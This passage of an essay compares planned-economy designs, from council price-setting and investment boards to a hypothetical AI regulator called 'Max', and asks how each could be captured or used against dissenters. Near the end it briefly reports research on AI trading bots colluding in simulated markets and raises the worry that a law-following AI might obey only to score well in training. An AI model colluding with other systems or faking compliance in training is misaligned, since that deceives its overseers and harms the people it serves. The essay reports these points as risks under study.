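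Each year a board publishes estimated prices for goods, materials, pollution and different kinds of work. Every workplace proposes what it will make and what it will need, and every neighbourhood proposes what it will consume. The board adds up the proposals, raises the price of anything in short supply, lowers the price of anything in surplus, and publishes the new prices. Everyone then revises their proposals, and this repeats until supply matches demand. The solver in the kitchen example set the prices of flour and oven time in much the same way, except that here people do the guessing. A bakery that wants inputs valued at 520 to make bread valued at 500 has to improve its proposal or persuade the other councils that the prices leave out a benefit, such as the apprentices it trains.

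The design is harder to seize than Cockshott and Cottrell's. No central office issues orders, and if the board changes prices by a fixed public rule, anyone with a copy of the proposals can check its sums. A worker who falls out with one workplace can apply to another. The risk comes from neighbours and colleagues. Pay depends on co-workers' judgement of each person's effort, so a dissenter's income depends on their tolerance. A magazine with unpopular views would need other councils to agree that it deserves paper. People who enjoy meetings would also have more influence, and a workplace that understates what it can do would get an easier workload, unless similar workplaces expose it.

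### Boards that expect to disagree

The British economist Pat Devine would leave more to the market. In *Democracy and Economic Planning* (1988), he proposes that shops and factories keep buying and selling what existing plants can make, while a body of workers, customers, suppliers and affected towns negotiates whether to open, expand or close plants. If a country had one cement plant too many, the towns with plants, the builders and the railway would have to work out which one closes and what its workers get in return.

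Aaron Benanav, of Cornell University, proposes something similar but doesn't count on people agreeing. In *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function*, Benanav (2025) suggests that society set aside a fixed share of its resources each year, say 20 per cent, and divide it among about twenty boards for sectors such as health, housing and energy. Workers, users and local communities, perhaps with technical experts, would elect the members. Firms would apply for money for projects and describe benefits such as cleaner air or easier shifts without converting them into money.

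Suppose three projects cost the same. The first cuts emissions by 5 tonnes and working time by 2 hours a week, the second by 3 tonnes and 1 hour, and the third by 1 tonne and 4 hours. Technical reviewers can reject the second because the first is better on both counts. Choosing between the first and third requires a judgement about how much cutting emissions matters compared with rest, so the board votes.

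*Beyond capitalism* (Benanav, 2026) describes an economy that keeps markets in a changed form. It has two separate digital currencies, credits for consumption and points for production, so that people can't turn their income into ownership of a firm. Benanav would introduce this system through a series of reforms, each shifting the balance of power enough to allow the next.

Someone who wanted to control this economy would have to capture many boards instead of one planner. But somebody also has to set each board's budget, and Benanav leaves open whether that happens by survey, negotiation or a political process. A government that controlled the budgets could underfund the boards he lists for communication and information or for civic associations. Firms "in good standing" would receive money for maintenance automatically, so a critical newspaper could keep its old presses running as long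 as it stayed in good standing, but it would need a board's approval for new ones.

Arrow's theorem also matters for the boards, whose decisions Benanav accepts will be chaotic and partly incoherent. He sees this as a strength because the economy can keep moving without agreement. But when every proposal would lose to some other, whoever sets the order of votes can often pick the winner. Drawing the order by lot would help. Benanav also wants to allow vetoes of projects that undermine what people care about, but if five groups each independently block one project in ten, only 59 per cent of projects survive.

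### An AI that corrects prices

In *Max*, Edward Parson (2020), a law professor at UCLA, imagines an AI of that name with unlimited computing power and asks what it should be allowed to control. He rejects letting Max tell every firm what to make and gives it a smaller job, because managers would still hide things from it and skim off materials, and it might have to force people to work.

In the version Parson prefers, people choose their own jobs and purchases, firms compete, and buyers and sellers agree on prices. Max then adds a tax or subsidy to cover effects on other people. If a sack of fertiliser sells for 45 and does 10 worth of damage to a river, the buyer pays 55. A farmer who values the sack at 50 stops buying it, while one who values it at 70 still buys it. Max would also take away profits that come from monopoly power. Economists call these corrections Pigovian taxes, after Arthur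 Pigou, so Parson calls this version Pigovian Max. It is hardly central planning, since no authority decides what the country makes, and Parson says it looks more like a regulator.

Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* objects that such schemes ignore how property, prices and profit generate information and guide innovation. Pigovian Max keeps all three, so the objection applies mainly to its treatment of monopoly profits, which can reward invention. Parson suggests rewarding inventors with prizes or extra payments instead, but Max would then have to judge what an invention is worth.

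The public would set a few numbers: how much inequality matters, how much the future counts, how much risk to accept, and how to weigh consumption against things like the environment. A legislature or a jury of randomly chosen citizens could set them. Voting can work well when the choice is a single number, as each of these is, but few voters would guess what the numbers do. In the earlier example of a country deciding how much to save, cutting the discount rate from 3 per cent to zero made consumption fall by about 41 per cent. Voters would need forecasts, and the people who prepare them could steer the vote.

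Parson thinks capture is the biggest risk. Anyone who could bias Max's decisions even slightly might become extremely rich or reshape society, and Max's apparent neutrality would hide the bias. Limiting the public vote to a few numbers keeps special interests out of that vote, but he admits that turning those numbers into actual prices takes many technical steps.

The danger is worst if Max sets a separate price for each customer. It could charge poor people less, but also charge a critic of the government more for paper, rent and train tickets. Parson starts with an appealing case, a tax on firms that make their workers miserable, and asks what would stop officials from then taxing grumpy people or followers of an unpopular religion. A law requiring the same adjustment for everyone who buys the same product would remove most of this danger, and the government could give poor buyers cash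 instead.

People could refuse Max more easily than a full planner, because they could change employers or start a firm. But the adjustments work only if people can't avoid them through private trade, so Parson's state would have to suppress black markets. Such markets kept many North Koreans alive when their rations stopped. Parson doubts that any country would adopt Max all at once, except in a crisis that weakened the firms that would otherwise block it. Such a crisis would probably weaken courts and opposition parties too.

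### Who overruled the algorithm?

Politicians kept open cement plants that the Soviet optimal planners' program would have closed as inefficient or too far from their customers. Said, who draws on a 1973 book by the economist Michael Ellman, doesn't report which officials decided this or why. Weitzman (1975), in *Review of Planning Problems in the USSR*, thought Ellman read too much into the theory but found his case studies of working programs especially valuable.

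Cement is heavy and cheap, so a plant in the wrong place can waste more on transport than it saves in production. *Soviet Planning and Spatial Efficiency* describes how Soviet planners made this mistake in the 1930s by building up the industry in Ukraine, where production was cheaper, and neglecting the east. Producing in the west saved only 7 per cent of what production would have cost with the best locations, and the Ukrainian build-up was the main reason the industry's waste of resources grew.

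The program may well have been right about cost. Whether it was right to close the plants depends on what happened to the workers, whom it probably counted only as an expense. Suppose a plant delivers 200,000 tonnes of cement a year at 12 roubles a tonne, and other plants could deliver it for 10. Keeping the plant open wastes 400,000 roubles a year, or 800 for each of its 500 workers. If each worker would lose less than 800 a year from the closure, the government could close the plant, compensate everyone and have money left. If the town has no other work and they would lose more than that, the veto protects them from a loss the program didn't count.

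Part of the trouble with the Soviet vetoes was that nobody can tell which kind they were, because officials didn't have to publish what a decision cost or whom it helped. A democratic planner could require officials to publish both, let the affected town ask for the veto, and make it expire after a few years so that somebody has to defend it again. Said gives the example of a program that recommends doubling the price of heating oil in winter, a case in which most people would probably want politicians to interfere. Even there, giving poor households money for heating might protect them at less cost than holding the price down for everyone.

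The power to change rations by order can also cause harm, as it did in the Soviet famine. A one-way rule could let a court or a region stop the program from cutting a ration, but forbid officials to order any cut the program didn't propose. This would have blocked the worst decisions of 1932. It would fail after a very bad harvest, because every region would block its own cut and the rations would total more than the available food, so the law would also need a rule for sharing a shortage.

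### Safeguards under any design

A guaranteed minimum is the simplest safeguard, and in the example of grain for two regions it reduced output by only 7 per cent. The minimum isn't guaranteed if the planner can remove it, so changing it should take more than one body, for instance a large majority in parliament and the approval of a court. A separate agency could hand out the rations, knowing only people's names, ages and medical needs, so that it couldn't punish voters for their politics. Venezuela's Fatherland Card made such punishment possible. Someone outside the planner's control also has to look for violations, a step the 2026 simulation of planning left out by setting violations to zero in advance.

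Independent audits detect widespread abuse much more reliably than abuse of a few people. Suppose officials have tampered with 1 per cent of a million ration decisions. An auditor who checks 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the officials have targeted only 100 people, the chance is 3 per cent. Those 100 need somewhere to complain, and a judge who can order the planner to show how it calculated their rations. The auditor also needs figures the planner can't edit, such as death records from hospitals or satellite estimates of the harvest.

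Some advocates would split the planner into several public bodies that run factories and housing and compete for workers and tenants. A person turned away by one body could go to another. This gives up some of the coordination that made planning attractive, and it protects dissenters only if the bodies don't share a blacklist the way the Hollywood studios did. AI planners might cooperate without anyone telling them to. An essay from the University at Buffalo cites work by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which AI trading bots tried to collude in simulated stock markets.

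Freedom to leave the country limits what any planner can do, but it helps some people much more than others. Ana, the talented worker from the earlier example, did far worse under the planner who knew her ability than in a market, so she would emigrate. Ben would want to stay, but the planner would have less to share with him once Ana had gone. That gives a planner a reason to close the border. East Germany lost around 2.7 million people between 1949 and 1961, many of them young and skilled, and then built the Berlin Wall.

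People can also partly exit the plan without leaving the country. Soviet families could keep garden plots and sell what they grew, and by the 1970s the plots produced about a quarter of the country's farm output on roughly 3 per cent of the farmland. Growing their own food also gave these families at least a little protection against starvation.

Building AI systems that refuse illegal orders might also help. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that developers should design AI agents to do this even when the orders come from the people they work for. In a country with working courts, this could replace some of the protection lost when software takes over from officials with consciences. It would do little where the ruler writes the law. In August 1932 the Soviet government made stealing grain from a collective farm punishable by death, or by ten years in prison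 if there were mitigating circumstances, and officials used the decree against hungry people who had taken a few ears of wheat. A law-abiding AI would have enforced that decree, so the AI would need to obey a constitution that the ruler can't rewrite alone. Its developers would also need to know that it wasn't obeying only to score well in training.

### Keep the market and share the money

Left-wing critics of planning suggest the simpler approach of leaving production to markets and changing who has the money. Shalizi describes his own ideal as old-fashioned social democracy or market socialism. His view in the notebook *Planned Economies (2021)* is that planning within an economy, such as deciding where to build dams and power grids, is unavoidable, but that planning the whole economy is much harder.

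Economic theory strongly supports this answer. Under certain conditions, including competition and no harmful side effects, a government can reach any efficient outcome by moving money between people and then letting them trade. If the government takes a fixed 0.95 units from Ana, gives them to Ben and lets both work as much as they like, Ana will choose to work 1.26 and Ben 0.63, and each will consume 1.58. The planner who knew their abilities ordered the same amounts. Nobody has to tell Ana and Ben what to do, though Ana is no better off than she was under the planner.

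But the charge has to depend on Ana's ability, which real governments can't see. They tax what people earn or own instead, which reduces output somewhat but also means they learn less about people.

Redistribution gives a ruler fewer ways to punish someone than central planning does. A government that cut off a critic's benefits would hurt the critic, but the critic could still look for a job and buy food from any shop. A government can also cut everyone's payments. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it, leaving $1,022. Residents sued and lost. Alaskans who depended on the money had a worse year, but they kept their jobs and their votes, and the governor didn't win re-election.

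Widely spread ownership might last longer. In *A Future for Socialism* (1994), the economist John Roemer proposed giving every adult an equal number of coupons to spend on shares in firms. People would receive dividends and could swap shares but not sell them for cash, and the shares would return to the state when their owners died. The ban on selling matters. When Russia privatised its industry in the early 1990s, it gave citizens vouchers they could sell, and many poor people sold them cheaply to buyers who ended up controlling the firms.

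Either change would be hard to get adopted, because owners who would lose by it can spend part of their fortunes to stop it, just as officials who profit from a plan can resist giving it up.
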